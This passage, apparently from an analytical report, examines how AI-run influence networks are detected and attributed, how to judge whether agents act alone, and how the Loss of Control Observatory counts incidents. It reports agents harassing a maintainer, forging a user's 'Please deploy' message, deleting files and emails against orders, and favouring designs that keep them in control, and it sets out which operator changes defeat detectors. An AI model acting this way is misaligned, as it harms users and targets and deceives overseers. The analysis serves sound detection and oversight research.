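Coordination also helped expose an early network of Twitter accounts that used a language model, which Yang and Menczer found through ChatGPT's refusals. They searched for the phrase "as an AI language model" and found it in 12,226 tweets from 9,112 accounts. When they checked 100 of the accounts, about three-quarters seemed to be people quoting ChatGPT, so the phrase alone was a poor test. But many of the likely bots kept linking to the same three websites. They found 1,140 accounts that did so and named the network after one of the sites, fox8.news.

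The websites shared an IP address, and all three domains were registered within two days of each other. The accounts also replied to each other unusually often. The chance that one had replied to another was 0.2%, compared with 0.016% among the other accounts that had posted the phrase. Those other accounts are a better comparison than a random sample of Twitter users because they also shared an interest in AI.

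Detectors that scored accounts or posts one at a time did badly. Botometer flagged almost none of the 1,140 fox8 accounts as bots. GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI-written text, gave scores near zero even to the refusals. OpenAI's own detector reached an F1 of 0.84 on equal numbers of fox8 accounts and people, so Yang and Menczer tried it on 1,986 random Twitter accounts. It labelled 815 of them as bots, but when they examined the 250 with the highest scores, only a few looked suspicious. Some of the rest had posted little except "thank you" or "amen", which the detector scored as AI-written.

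All 1,140 accounts had posted the giveaway phrase, so the count leaves out any members of the network that never did. Yang and Menczer called fox8 "likely the tip of the iceberg" because other operators might be more careful. An operator using a model without safeguards wouldn't even need to filter out refusals.

Some operators are still careless and let their accounts repeat text. Model Republic's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers*, from November 2026, describes more than 400 accounts that sided with the chip maker Nvidia. Six of them made the same argument in nearly the same words, and another posted the same reply three times in eight minutes.

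### Accounts that write differently from one another

A language model can give every account its own wording at almost no cost. Alethea's *PromptPasta* (2025) describes at least 400 X accounts that mostly praised members of the Trump administration in slightly different words. Alethea, which sells software that matches similar posts, found the accounts harder to detect because their wording varied. But the accounts had other things in common. The operator had created most of them in batches on the same dates and reused some profile photos, and they posted mainly between 9 am and 6 pm US Eastern time on weekdays.

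A more careful operator would vary those as well. Antonakaki and Ioannidis measured how much such changes help by altering their invented campaigns one feature at a time. The table gives each detector's AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing:

| What the detector compares | Campaign it handles well | AUROC | Change by the operator | AUROC after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact text | Every channel posts the same text | 1.00 | Each channel rewords it | 0.36–0.53 |
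| Posting time | Channels post within five minutes | 0.95–0.97 | Posts spread over six hours | 0.42–0.54 |
| Links | Posts carry the same link | 1.00 | No link | No better than guessing |
| Wording | Reworded claims with distinctive names | 0.86–0.93 | Vague claims without names | 0.74–0.80 |
| Meaning | Four campaign posts per channel a day | 1.00 | One vague post a day | 0.87–0.94 |

The last detector converts each post into numbers that represent its meaning, so it can match an English post with a Russian one that makes the same claim. It was the only one to find every busy campaign, including those in two languages.

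The detector's scores for quiet campaigns make it look more accurate than it is. Among the ten channels it ranked as most suspicious, at most one belonged to the campaign. In the hardest case, each campaign channel made the claim once a day in its own style. To catch 80% of those channels, the detector also had to flag 16.6% of the ordinary ones. With ten campaign channels among up to 195 ordinary ones, it would flag eight channels correctly and up to about 32 wrongly. None of the wrong flags fell on Israeli channels, which the wording detector had wrongly flagged the most, so the choice of detector affects which community is wrongly flagged.

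These campaigns were simpler than a serious operation might be, because the channels had only two weeks of history. Qwen2.5-72B, an older open model, wrote the posts, and a current model would probably vary them more.

Antonakaki and Ioannidis also built a simulation in which the same model played 100 ordinary channels. The detector that compares meaning did little better than guessing in this simulation, because the simulated channels were about 40 times more alike than the real ones and a campaign no longer stood out. They warn that the same could happen on real platforms as more people write with language models. The effect should be weaker there, because real people use many different models and some use none. Some of the simulated ordinary channels also began repeating the campaign's claims, and the detector flagged several of them. On a real platform, people persuaded by a campaign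 could look like members of it.

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying their tone and content, adapt to people's reactions in real time, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. Current detection relies on finding accounts that are too alike to be independent, and a swarm could be designed to avoid that similarity.

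Genuine grassroots movements also come in sudden bursts, and an attacker could train a swarm to imitate them. Schroeder and colleagues propose that platforms monitor traffic continuously for coordination and submit to public audits. They expect this to make attacks more expensive and easier to discover, but not to prevent all of them. Much of the article is a forecast, and it separates documented findings from predictions.

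A New York Times investigation from September 2026, summarised by the Jerusalem Post, reported that Chinese and Iranian groups and two Israeli firms had used AI agents to run thousands of fake accounts. One of the firms, IntelEye, ran about 1,000 accounts that posted both for and against Israel's prime minister. IntelEye says this was defensive research and that its agents' comments weren't very successful. The case shows that agents can operate accounts on this scale, but not that they persuade anyone. It also doesn't show that ordinary researchers could have traced the campaigns, because American intelligence agencies and security experts did the tracing.

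### Four levels of attribution

Finding a cluster doesn't reveal who is behind it. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) even cites evidence that AI agents can produce the patterns of a real campaign without anyone directly controlling them. Claims about responsibility come in four levels, and each needs evidence that the one before it doesn't:

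| Claim | Evidence it needs | Other explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Same software | Identical error messages, traces of one model | Unrelated customers use the same product |
| Same operator | Shared servers, reused accounts, domains registered together | Two operators rent from one supplier |
| Named organisation | Company details in code or records, leaked documents | Someone planted or forged them |
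| State sponsor | Contracts, payments, internal orders | The firm had a different client, or acted for itself |

Shared software is the weakest evidence of a link. The security company Recorded Future (2025) investigated CopyCop, a network that tries to weaken support for Ukraine, and identified two uncensored versions of Meta's Llama 3 model that the network was probably running on its own servers. But anyone can download Llama, so another site that uses it may not belong to CopyCop.

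The accounts in Alethea's report on the midterms offer better evidence of a single operator. Their posts used 16 web domains, all of which sent visitors through the same redirect server to three fake news sites. Strangers can't normally route visitors through someone else's server, though they could copy a slogan. Alethea attributes the campaign with high confidence to Doppelgänger, a Russian state-backed operation run by two companies, the Social Design Agency and Structura. The campaign also hid reposts using a technique that Alethea had described in Doppelgänger's activity in 2024, but this is weaker evidence because anyone could have read the description. *Putin’s “Doppelgängers”* (Lyndell, 2026) lists Foreign Ministry officials and Security Council staff among the people involved.

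An earlier campaign shows how investigators can work up through the levels. In early 2024, several groups of researchers noticed fake accounts that attacked a UN agency for Palestinian refugees. According to FakeReporter (2024), an Israeli group that tracks disinformation, the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) suspected that a website belonged to the same network but couldn't prove it. In May, Meta linked the accounts to Stoic, a marketing firm in Tel Aviv, and FakeReporter then used Meta's report to strengthen the connection. NPR (2024) reports that the public source code of the campaign's websites contained "stoico", the firm's domain name. Someone else could have put the word there, but Meta had separately identified the same firm.

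The last step depended on financial records. Arab News reports that documents cited by the New York Times show an Israeli ministry allocated about $2 million and hired Stoic. Comparing posts could not have revealed this. When a similar set of accounts appeared later that year, DFRLab's *Sockpuppet network impersonating Americans and Canadians amplifies pro-Israel narratives on X* (2024) left open whether it was linked to the first.

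### One case with a name and one without

BlackCore, an Israeli company that sells influence campaigns, became known through an attack on three left-wing candidates in France's local elections of March 2026. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, found four websites with shared technical features and a group of suspicious accounts promoting them, according to SSRC's *VIGINUM Technical Report*. IRIS (2026), a French research institute, lists further evidence, including accounts located in Israel and data embedded in the sites. Viginum concluded only that the operation "could" share characteristics with BlackCore's activity.

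Other evidence came from documents about a BlackCore operation in Africa that were leaked to Reuters. When Reuters asked Meta about the operation, Meta said the network behind it was tied to the French campaign and had originated in Israel, but didn't name a culprit. Meta's private data therefore connected the company named in the documents to the campaign in France. In September, The Citizen Lab's *BlackCore’s Influence Operations for Hire* (2026) examined the company's digital infrastructure and identified another campaign, in which BlackCore had trained government employees in Angola and supervised them as they launched an influence operation.

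Nobody has publicly established who paid for the French campaign. 112.ua's *BlackCore Digital Interference in Elections Exposed by France* quotes Viginum's chief as saying that its investigations "did not allow us to identify the sponsor or sponsors". TRT World's *Israeli firm BlackCore meddled in New York, Scotland, Angola, Togo elections* reports that France has asked Israel for help. So a government agency, a platform, several newspapers and a university laboratory together reached the third level but not the fourth.

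With the PromptPasta accounts, Alethea got no further than the second. One account had posted what looked like a model's error message, and Alethea got exactly the same words from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which suggests that Gemini generated at least some of the posts. (When Alethea asked Gemini about the message, the answer was that it sounded like a Google model, but this adds little because models can't reliably identify where a text came from.) The shared creation dates and photos are good evidence of one operator. But the accounts posted no links, so there were no websites or servers to trace, and nobody leaked any documents.

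The posts gave no clear sign of a client either. After the US Justice Department said in July 2025 that it would not release a "client list" from the Epstein files, some of the accounts defended the decision and others attacked Trump over it. Alethea thinks the model's posts reflected the mood online because its operator hadn't given it a strict script.

### False trails

Operators sometimes plant evidence that points to someone else. The International Burke Institute describes itself as an expert community based in Israel, but OpenAI calls it the core of a Russian influence operation, according to Fortune (2026). CFR's *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations* reports that the institute's promoters used VPNs, which hide a user's real location, and told ChatGPT to remove linguistic clues that they were Russian. An observer who relied on the language of the posts and the institute's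 stated address would have looked in the wrong country. OpenAI knew about the instruction because it had the prompts. The institute disputes press coverage of OpenAI's findings.

Clues that are easy to fake are weak evidence. X lists the United States as the location of about 80% of the accounts that defended Nvidia, but warns in nearly every case that the location may be wrong. The PromptPasta accounts were active during American office hours, but any scheduling program can arrange that from anywhere. Documents can also be forged, so the BlackCore papers became much more convincing once Meta had linked the operation they described to the French campaign.

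False claims about who runs a set of accounts can also spread without an operator planting them. After strikes on data centres belonging to Yandex, a Russian internet company, viral posts claimed that "Russian bots" supporting right-wing movements in Germany, Britain and the United States had gone quiet. Graphika checked the claim in *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* and found no notable decline in activity.

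## Judging whether an agent acts alone or a person directs it

Investigators who find out who runs an account still don't know how much that person does. The owner might write every post, or might have started an agent weeks ago and forgotten about it. The difference affects who is to blame for a post and whether the post is evidence of how AI agents behave when nobody is directing them.

### Degrees of autonomy

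It helps to separate four arrangements, because an outside observer would look for different evidence of each:

| Arrangement | What the person does | Evidence visible from outside | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person writes the text | Publishes their own words under the agent's name | Spelling mistakes, slow replies, silence at night | A model told to write carelessly and keep office hours |
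| A person prompts each act | Tells the agent to reply to a particular post | Fluent text that appears only when the person is awake | An agent that reacts to other people's posts |
| A person sets a goal | Gives the agent a task and lets it choose the steps | Long unbroken activity, new approaches after a failure | A person who sends short prompts along the way |
| A schedule runs without anyone | Sets a timer and leaves | Regular activity, day and night, for weeks | A fixed script with no language model |

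Real agents often combine a schedule, which sets when they act, with a goal or a personality file, which determines what they try to do. Someone could tell an agent to write posts attacking anyone who criticises a company, schedule it to run on a timer, and go on holiday. Nobody would be directing the individual posts, but they would still do what that person wanted. Evidence about timing can therefore show that an agent ran unattended, but not whose idea its posts were.

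### Measuring the rhythm of posts

In the first days of Moltbook, a site where only AI agents may post, agents seemed to claim consciousness, start a religion and turn against humanity. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) tries to determine whether they did so unprompted. The revised version covers 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments by 55,932 agents, from the site's launch in late January 2026 to February 10.

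Agents on Moltbook typically run on OpenClaw, an open-source harness that stays active on its owner's computer. A timer called the "heartbeat" regularly wakes the agent to go through a checklist. According to Li, Moltbook's instructions told agents to check the site every four hours or more. They would look at what was new, decide whether to post and go dormant again. Li reasoned that an agent left alone would post at regular intervals, and that the intervals would become irregular if a person stepped in.

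To measure this, Li calculated the coefficient of variation (CoV) of the gaps between each agent's posts:

CoV = standard deviation of the gaps ÷ mean gap

The standard deviation measures how far the gaps typically are from their mean. Gaps of 30, 31, 29 and 30 minutes have a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of about 0.7, so the CoV is 0.02. Gaps of 5, 90, 12 and 240 minutes have a mean of 86.75 and a standard deviation of 94.6, so the CoV is 1.09. Dividing by the mean allows an agent that posts every hour to be compared with one that posts every day.

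Li left out comments, since agents may write them in response to others, and classified only the 9,838 agents with at least five posts:

| CoV | Category | Agents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | Very regular | 584 | 5.9% |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | Regular | 926 | 9.4% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Mixed | 2,941 | 29.9% |
| 1.0 to 2.0 | Irregular | 3,722 | 37.8% |
| Above 2.0 | Very irregular | 1,665 | 16.9% |

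Li treats agents with a CoV below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced. Of the agents that posted often enough to classify, 15.3% fell in the autonomous group and 54.8% in the human-influenced group. The autonomous group contains 1,510 agents, under 3% of all those in the study.

Li didn't know for certain whether a person was directing any of these agents, so the method has no measured precision or recall. Li compared the timing categories with two other possible signs of human involvement, promotional wording and the kind of X account that owned the agent, and found no significant association with either.

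### Tracing six viral stories

Li then searched for the earliest post or comment containing keywords for each of six stories. The table shows how regularly its author posted and how much rarer the subject became after a shutdown of the site in early February:

| Story | Timing of the first author | Fall after the shutdown | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.53-fold | Human |
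| "Crustafarianism", a crustacean religion | Irregular | 2.88-fold | Human |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | 2.48-fold | Human |
| Hostility to humans | Mixed (0.88) | 7.22-fold | Human |
| "My human", a phrase for an agent's owner | Not classified | 3.93-fold | Suggested by the platform |
| Secret languages | Not classified | 1.55-fold | Unclear |

No story began with a clearly regular agent, and Li concludes that people probably staged most of the stories. But Li could classify only four of the six first authors. Since 84.7% of classified agents are not regular, four picked at random would include no regular agents about 51% of the time (0.847⁴), so the result would be unremarkable even if timing had nothing to do with who started the stories.

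The keywords were also broad. The search for posts about consciousness included "awareness" and "existence", and the first match discussed error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI. That post may have been unrelated to the ones that later made headlines.

A story could fade after the shutdown for reasons other than people losing interest in prompting it. For example, Li attributes the fall in "my human" to an interruption in the platform's own suggestions, and the novelty of the other subjects may have worn off.

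The evidence about "my human" is the most direct, because the phrase appeared in a file that Moltbook supplied to agents. In that file, Moltbook suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with, so neither the agents nor their owners needed to come up with the phrase.

There is also better evidence than timing that people were behind some of the drama. According to Li, Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute traced several of the most viral screenshots to people's marketing accounts or to posts that didn't exist on Moltbook.

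### The shutdown as a natural experiment

After security researchers found that Moltbook's database was open to anyone, the site went offline for 44 hours, according to Li. It also reset the agents' login tokens, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li takes this as confirmation that people were directing the irregular agents, and uses it as the main test of the method.

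An agent's early return is weak evidence that a person was directing it. Every agent needed a person to reconnect it, so an early return shows that its owner was paying attention that day. That owner may well have prompted posts too, but could also have reconnected the agent and left it alone.

The shutdown could also make a regular agent look irregular. Suppose an agent posted exactly every four hours for three days, went silent for 44 hours, then posted every four hours for another three days. Its gaps would have a CoV of about 1.3, which would put it among the human-influenced agents. Li describes removing gaps of under a second but doesn't mention removing the gap caused by the shutdown. If that gap stayed in the data, agents that had posted before the shutdown and came back early would tend to count as irregular whatever their owners did.

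The study is also inconsistent in places. The 36.9% doesn't match the 54.8% of agents classed as irregular in the main results. Li says in one place that human-operated agents returned first and in another that heartbeat-driven agents resumed before people re-engaged. The stated start and end times of the shutdown are 68 hours apart, not 44, though 44 would fit if the site went down a day later, on February 1. Even then, the data include comments from February 2, when the site was supposedly offline. Li warns that errors may remain because the study took less than three weeks and relied heavily on AI tools.

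### Why timing can mislead

Regular posting is good evidence of a timer, but a timer can run without an AI agent. A simple script that posts the same advert every four hours has a CoV near zero. A person can also write a week's posts in advance and schedule them, and Li acknowledges that an operator could prompt an agent at regular intervals to imitate a heartbeat.

Irregular posting is even harder to interpret, because the heartbeat only wakes the agent, which then decides whether to post. Suppose it posts at each wake-up with probability p. The number of wake-ups from one post to the next has a mean of 1/p and a standard deviation of √(1 − p)/p, so:

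CoV = √(1 − p)

An agent that posts at half its wake-ups, chosen at random, has a CoV of 0.71 and would count as mixed, even if no person has intervened. Its CoV falls below 0.5 only if it posts at more than three-quarters of them. If an agent instead responds to events that arrive at random moments, the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts equals their mean, so its CoV is 1, which is where Li's human-influenced category begins.

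Moltbook also changed its schedule during the study. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) compared archived copies of the site's instructions and found that on February 5 the site began telling agents to check in every 30 minutes instead of every few hours. An agent that posted at every check-in, for five days at four-hour intervals and then five days at half-hour intervals, would have a CoV of 1.24 and look human-influenced even though it had followed its instructions exactly.

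The study's results for shorter periods are consistent with these problems. Li classed 47.9% of agents as autonomous in the four days after the restart and 39.3% in the next four, compared with 15.3% over the full fourteen days. These periods cover different sets of agents, which may explain some of the difference.

Zerhoudi and colleagues also measured the 100 most active agents that were still posting or commenting at the end of a 40-day period. They classed 99 as irregular, with a CoV above 0.7. One agent had taken 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, far too fast for a person to prompt each one. These figures include comments, so they don't directly test Li's method, but they show that automated activity can come in bursts followed by long silences.

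Heavy automation doesn't rule out human direction either. Li found four accounts that had written 32.4% of the comments collected up to February 5, nearly all of them on that day. When two or more of these accounts commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Software must have posted comments at that rate, but Li thinks a single person ran the accounts to flood the site. Such a case doesn't fit well on a scale from "autonomous" to "human".

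How accounts respond to a change in agents' instructions may be a better test of automation than the timing of their posts. Around March 1, Moltbook told agents not to post just because it had been a while, and Zerhoudi and colleagues found that daily posts fell by 48%. People posting by hand had little reason to follow a checklist written for agents, so the fall suggests that much of the posting came from software that did. However, the evidence covers only four days after the change, and the number of posts had varied widely before it. If the instruction did cause the fall, Moltbook's operators influenced thousands of agents at once by editing a text file, without involving the agents' owners.

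### What Moltbook's database revealed

Wiz, a cloud security company, found that a key in Moltbook's public code gave anyone access to the site's entire database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the 1.5 million registered agents belonged to about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 each. One person could register any number of agents, and the site had no way to check that an "agent" was AI. A person could also post under an agent's name by sending a simple web request. Wiz concluded that the network was "largely humans operating fleets of bots" (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

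The ratio of 88 to 1 is good evidence that the number of registered agents was inflated, but it doesn't show that people directed them. Someone with 88 agents has less time to prompt each one than someone with a single agent. Most of the registered agents probably did nothing, since Li found only 4% as many agents, or fewer, that had posted or commented. Li also identified 18,651 owner accounts, or about one for every three active agents. That ratio is approximate because some agents on the site have no owner who has claimed them through an X account, as Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu (2026) point out in *MoltGraph*.

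The ability to post directly is a bigger problem for anyone studying the agents, because a post may not have come from an agent. Wiz also found that anyone could edit existing posts, and confirmed this by changing one. Moltbook closed that gap early on February 1. Li dates the first posts about consciousness, Crustafarianism, cryptocurrency and hostility to humans between January 28 and 30, so someone other than the named agent could have written or altered any of them, though neither source shows that this happened.

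Even the full database couldn't have shown who directed an ordinary agent. It held owners' email addresses and agents' private messages to one another, but an owner's instructions to an OpenClaw agent would normally be on the owner's computer and with the company running the model.

Some later research makes narrower claims. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) studied accounts including one that posted 6,384 times in 15 days. The researchers thought substantial automation was likely, but they had not checked that every account was non-human, so they limited their conclusions to the text.

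### MJ Rathbun and the matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026, an account called MJ Rathbun opened a pull request to change matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed it because the project requires that a person who understands the code be involved. The agent then published a blog post that accused him of prejudice and insecurity. Willison (2026) noted that the account's profile was full of crustacean emoji, a common theme among OpenClaw agents.

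Shambaugh wrote about the attack in four parts, three of them before the agent's operator came forward. In the first, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he judged that more than likely no person had told the agent to do it. He based this largely on how people use OpenClaw, often leaving agents to run for days, which is only weak evidence about this agent. In the second, he wrote that someone might have ordered the attack or told the agent to retaliate when crossed, or the behaviour might have emerged from its personality file, which an OpenClaw agent can rewrite. He asked for help analysing the agent's activity.

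Using data that a reader showed him how to collect, Shambaugh found that the agent had been active on GitHub for 59 hours without a long break, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and had published the attack eight hours in. One person could hardly have kept that up by hand, so the pattern is strong evidence of automation. It is much weaker evidence about who ordered the attack, because an operator could easily have been awake eight hours in and sent a single message.

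Shambaugh also tried to use the times of day when the agent was active, but many of its actions were replies to other people. Its activity therefore seemed to show when American GitHub users were awake rather than when the operator was. An observer who mistook that pattern for the operator's working hours could have misjudged both the operator's location and the degree of human control.

The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February, according to The Decoder, and described the agent as a "social experiment". The account that Shambaugh published in the fourth part can be compared with the earlier evidence:

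| Question | What public activity suggested | What the operator said |
|---|---|---|
| Was it an AI agent? | Very probably | Yes, OpenClaw on a virtual machine |
| What kept it working? | Some automatic process that ran day and night | Scheduled reminders to check mentions, find projects and submit code |
| Was a person involved? | Perhaps, since the agent mentioned receiving guidance after the attack | Yes, mostly through replies of five to ten words |
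| Did a person order the attack? | Unclear, though Shambaugh thought it unlikely | No |
| Did a person read it before publication? | Unclear | No |
| Why was the agent so combative? | Perhaps it had rewritten its personality file | The file included "Don't stand down", but the operator didn't know when that line appeared |

The operator's account agrees with the evidence of automation but also describes human involvement that was mostly invisible from outside. The agent had a schedule and a general goal, to fix bugs in scientific software, but the operator also sent it prompts. When the agent reported a comment on its work, the operator would usually tell it to respond without asking. The agent then chose the wording, but the operator had decided to let it reply.

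The statement appeared on the agent's own blog, which is good evidence that whoever wrote it controlled the agent. The rest of the statement is harder to verify because the operator was anonymous, had a reason to play down their role and released no record of the prompts. In one sentence, the operator even writes that they did tell the agent what to say or how to respond, although the context suggests the word "not" is missing. The operator also left the agent running for six days after the attack.

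Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person wrote it or had a model write it in an ordinary chat. He cited the speed and length of the agent's posts, and how their style differed from the operator's statement, which had spelling mistakes and used curly apostrophes instead of straight ones. These clues help show that a model wrote the attack, but not whether someone asked for it, because the model would have written the text either way.

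Shambaugh supported the 5% possibility by citing Li's study as showing that 54% of Moltbook activity came from people posing as bots. But the 54% is the share of classified agents that posted irregularly, so it doesn't measure how often people pretend to be agents.

The 75% also covers two situations in which the operator would bear different amounts of blame. The operator may have written a combative personality file and then paid little attention, or the agent may have made the file more combative on its own. Shambaugh found support for both. The error in "Your a scientific programming God!" looks like a person's, while other lines resemble a model's writing, and OpenClaw's default file contains text inviting the agent to update it.

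He argues that the exact degree of autonomy matters little to potential targets, since personalised harassment is now easy to carry out and hard to trace either way. That is a fair point about the harm, but whether a person directed the attack still matters for assigning blame and preventing a repeat. If the operator ordered it, stricter limits on self-editing wouldn't have stopped it.

A complete record of the operator's messages and of changes to the personality file would come much closer to showing whether MJ Rathbun acted alone. Providers can measure autonomy from the prompts they receive, but the operator told Shambaugh that the agent switched between models from several companies so that no single company would see everything it did.

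## Counting incidents from conversations that users post

Some operators post screenshots of part of that record themselves, usually because their agent did something they hadn't asked for.

The Loss of Control Observatory collects such posts from X. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, runs it with funding from the UK government's AI Security Institute. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) say they developed the method because laboratory tests and incident databases both have limits. Laboratory tests can show that a model is able to deceive people, but the situations may be contrived, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently. Incident databases cover real events but mostly depend on journalists noticing them.

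The researchers define scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, meaning goals that differ from what the user or developer intends. They count a wider category, "scheming-related" behaviour, which includes misalignment or concealment alone, so an agent that openly ignores an instruction qualifies. A scheming-related incident is a distinct event for which a post gives clear evidence of such behaviour, which in practice means a score of at least 5 out of 9.

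### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

The first study covers October 12, 2025 to March 12, 2026, and has four stages:

1. **Collection.** The researchers searched X for posts that mentioned AI and contained either a word linked to scheming, such as "disobey", or a shocked reaction, such as "holy crap". Each post also needed an image or a link to a shared chatbot conversation. This produced 3,391,950 posts.
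2. **Screening.** A cheap language model removed posts that were clearly irrelevant. Its instructions were to keep anything borderline, and 183,420 posts remained.
3. **Scoring.** A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, read the text and images of each remaining post and scored it from 0 to 9. Only 895 posts scored 5 or more.
4. **Merging and review.** Software grouped posts about the same event, which left 698 incidents. The researchers then read the highest-scoring incidents and those that showed behaviour of special interest, and looked into the background of some.

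The paper's abstract calls the 183,420 posts "transcripts", but a post could pass the first screen with an image that wasn't a conversation. The table shows how the 698 incidents scored:

| Score | What it requires | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Clear evidence, with an innocent explanation less likely, but the evidence is partial, the behaviour minor or the source somewhat doubtful | 516 |
| 6 | Strong evidence of limited behaviour, such as one unexpected action | 152 |
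| 7 | Strong, verifiable evidence of concealment or of misalignment over several steps | 29 |
| 8 | As for 7, but more severe, more strategic or both misaligned and covert | 1 |
| 9 | Unambiguous evidence of serious, strategic and covert behaviour | 0 |

This score combines the strength of the evidence with the seriousness of the behaviour. A separate harm scale runs from 0, for no harm, to 6, for global and irrecoverable harm. Damage that needs only routine repair scores 2, and severe harm or disruption scores 4. Most of the harm in the study was minor or easy to reverse, although some people permanently lost data.

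### How far to trust the scores

To test the scoring, two experts and nine language models rated the same 52 posts. The researchers measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when raters agree perfectly. The kappa between the two experts was 0.70. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest agreement of any model with the experts' consensus, at 0.77. This doesn't show that the model is more reliable than a person, because a consensus evens out each expert's quirks and is easier to match.

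A test on 52 chosen posts also can't show how many of the 895 high-scoring posts are false alarms. Fewer than 0.5% of the screened posts scored 5 or more, so the screening has the same base-rate problem as bot detectors. If Claude wrongly gave a high score to one in 400 of the posts that didn't deserve one, that would produce about 456 false reports, half the total. Claude was instructed to choose the lower score when unsure and to treat doubtful cases as ordinary errors, which should help to prevent this.

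The only incident to score 8 was MJ Rathbun's attack on the matplotlib maintainer Shambaugh. The researchers had more than a screenshot, because Shambaugh had documented the attack and the agent's operator had published its personality file. They concluded that misalignment was a better explanation than malicious prompting. But that conclusion depends heavily on the operator's word, so even in the highest-scoring case it is unclear whether a human directed the attack.

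In another incident, Claude was working on a user's website and wrote itself a message in the user's voice that ended "Please deploy". It then published the site, deleting files in the process, and said the user had sent the message. Shaffer Shane and colleagues cite only the post. The incident's score of at least 5 means that Claude Opus 4.6 rated the evidence as clear and an innocent explanation as less likely. One innocent explanation is that the model generated the user's next message by mistake and then treated it as real, which would be a serious fault but not a deliberate lie.

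Later reports make the behaviour more believable. Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026) describes cases from the Observatory's August update in which agents inserted forged user messages or imitated a user's writing style to invent an instruction. Several independent reports would be harder to dismiss as a doctored screenshot, but they wouldn't show why the agents did it.

A genuine screenshot can still mislead if the user crops out the instruction that caused the behaviour or presses the agent until it "admits" to a motive. In one incident, an agent recommended a design that kept it in charge of other software, then called this a "control bias" when the user confronted it. A model may simply agree with an accusation, so the confession is weak evidence of what caused the recommendation. Shared links are better evidence because users can't edit the conversation, but many agents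 run in programs that don't offer them.

Counting events is also harder than counting posts. A single story, about an OpenClaw agent that deleted a user's emails despite orders to stop, accounted for 112 of the 895 posts. The researchers did a "manual review" of every group of three or more posts, and they list Claude Opus 4.6 as the tool for it. They split one group of five posts about Replit, a coding tool, into five incidents. But by their own descriptions, two of the posts repeat events from earlier posts and a third is a round-up of several agents' mistakes. The group also includes a database deletion that appears to be the one reported in a July 2025 news story, before the study period began. A few such errors barely affect the total, but they show that the study counts incidents by when they were posted rather than when they happened.

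### What the fivefold rise means

The first 32 days of the study produced 65 incidents and the last 32 produced 319, a 4.9-fold rise. That is far too large to be chance, but it could have many causes. The number of incidents that reach the count depends on five things:

incidents counted = agent tasks × incidents per task × share noticed × share posted × share found

If each of these grew by 38%, the count would grow fivefold. Only the second describes how agents behave.

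Shaffer Shane and colleagues tried to rule out that incidents rose only because people were talking more about the subject. Posts that passed the first screen rose 1.7-fold over the same period, and posts that combined AI with a negative reaction rose 1.3-fold. If incidents had only kept pace with the screened posts, the last month would have had about 111, not 319. In a regression, incidents grew by about 47% a month, or about 27% after the researchers controlled for both kinds of post.

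These adjustments make it unlikely that general chatter explains the whole rise. They don't account for the number of tasks people gave to agents, which could grow much faster than complaints about AI. OpenClaw and several new coding models came out during the study. Assuming that reporting stayed the same, incidents per task rose about 2.5-fold if people ran twice as many agent tasks in the last month as in the first, but fell by half if they ran ten times as many.

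The adjustments also don't cover changes in what people post. After a story like the deleted emails goes viral, a developer with a similar problem may be more likely to take a screenshot. The search could also have slightly favoured later months, because its keywords included products, such as OpenClaw, that didn't exist when the study period began. Shaffer Shane and colleagues list wider use, more capable models and changes in reporting as possible causes.

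### The later counts

The Observatory has continued to count incidents and, according to Sina, recorded 158 in June 2026 and 306 in July. In the 30 days to August 7 it recorded 338, or 11.3 a day, above the earlier peak of 10.5 a day in March. By August 9 it had identified 1,664 incidents. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) treats this as the total for 2026 alone, though the figure may include incidents from the first study.

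Incidents nearly doubled from June to July, but June was unusually low. July's average of 9.9 incidents a day was almost the same as in the last month of the first study. If the earlier growth of 47% a month had continued, July would have had about 1,800 incidents. The new record is only about 24 incidents above the old one over 30 days, a difference chance could easily produce.

The count also fell between March and June. The number of people using agents almost certainly didn't halve that spring, so something else must have reduced the count. Models may have improved, users may have lost interest in posting, or the Observatory may have changed its method. Public attention could equally have raised the July count. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* describes several incidents made public that summer, including by AI companies, in which models broke through their limits.

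The Observatory acknowledges these problems. According to InternetUA's *Кількість випадків неконтрольованої поведінки штучного інтелекту подвоїлась за місяць* (2026), it warns that the spread of AI tools and people's willingness to discuss problems both affect its figures. The News International reports that the Observatory also says a growing share of incidents show more severe deception. That share is less sensitive than the raw count to the number of users, but people may have become more likely to post the dramatic cases.

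### Comparison with databases built from news

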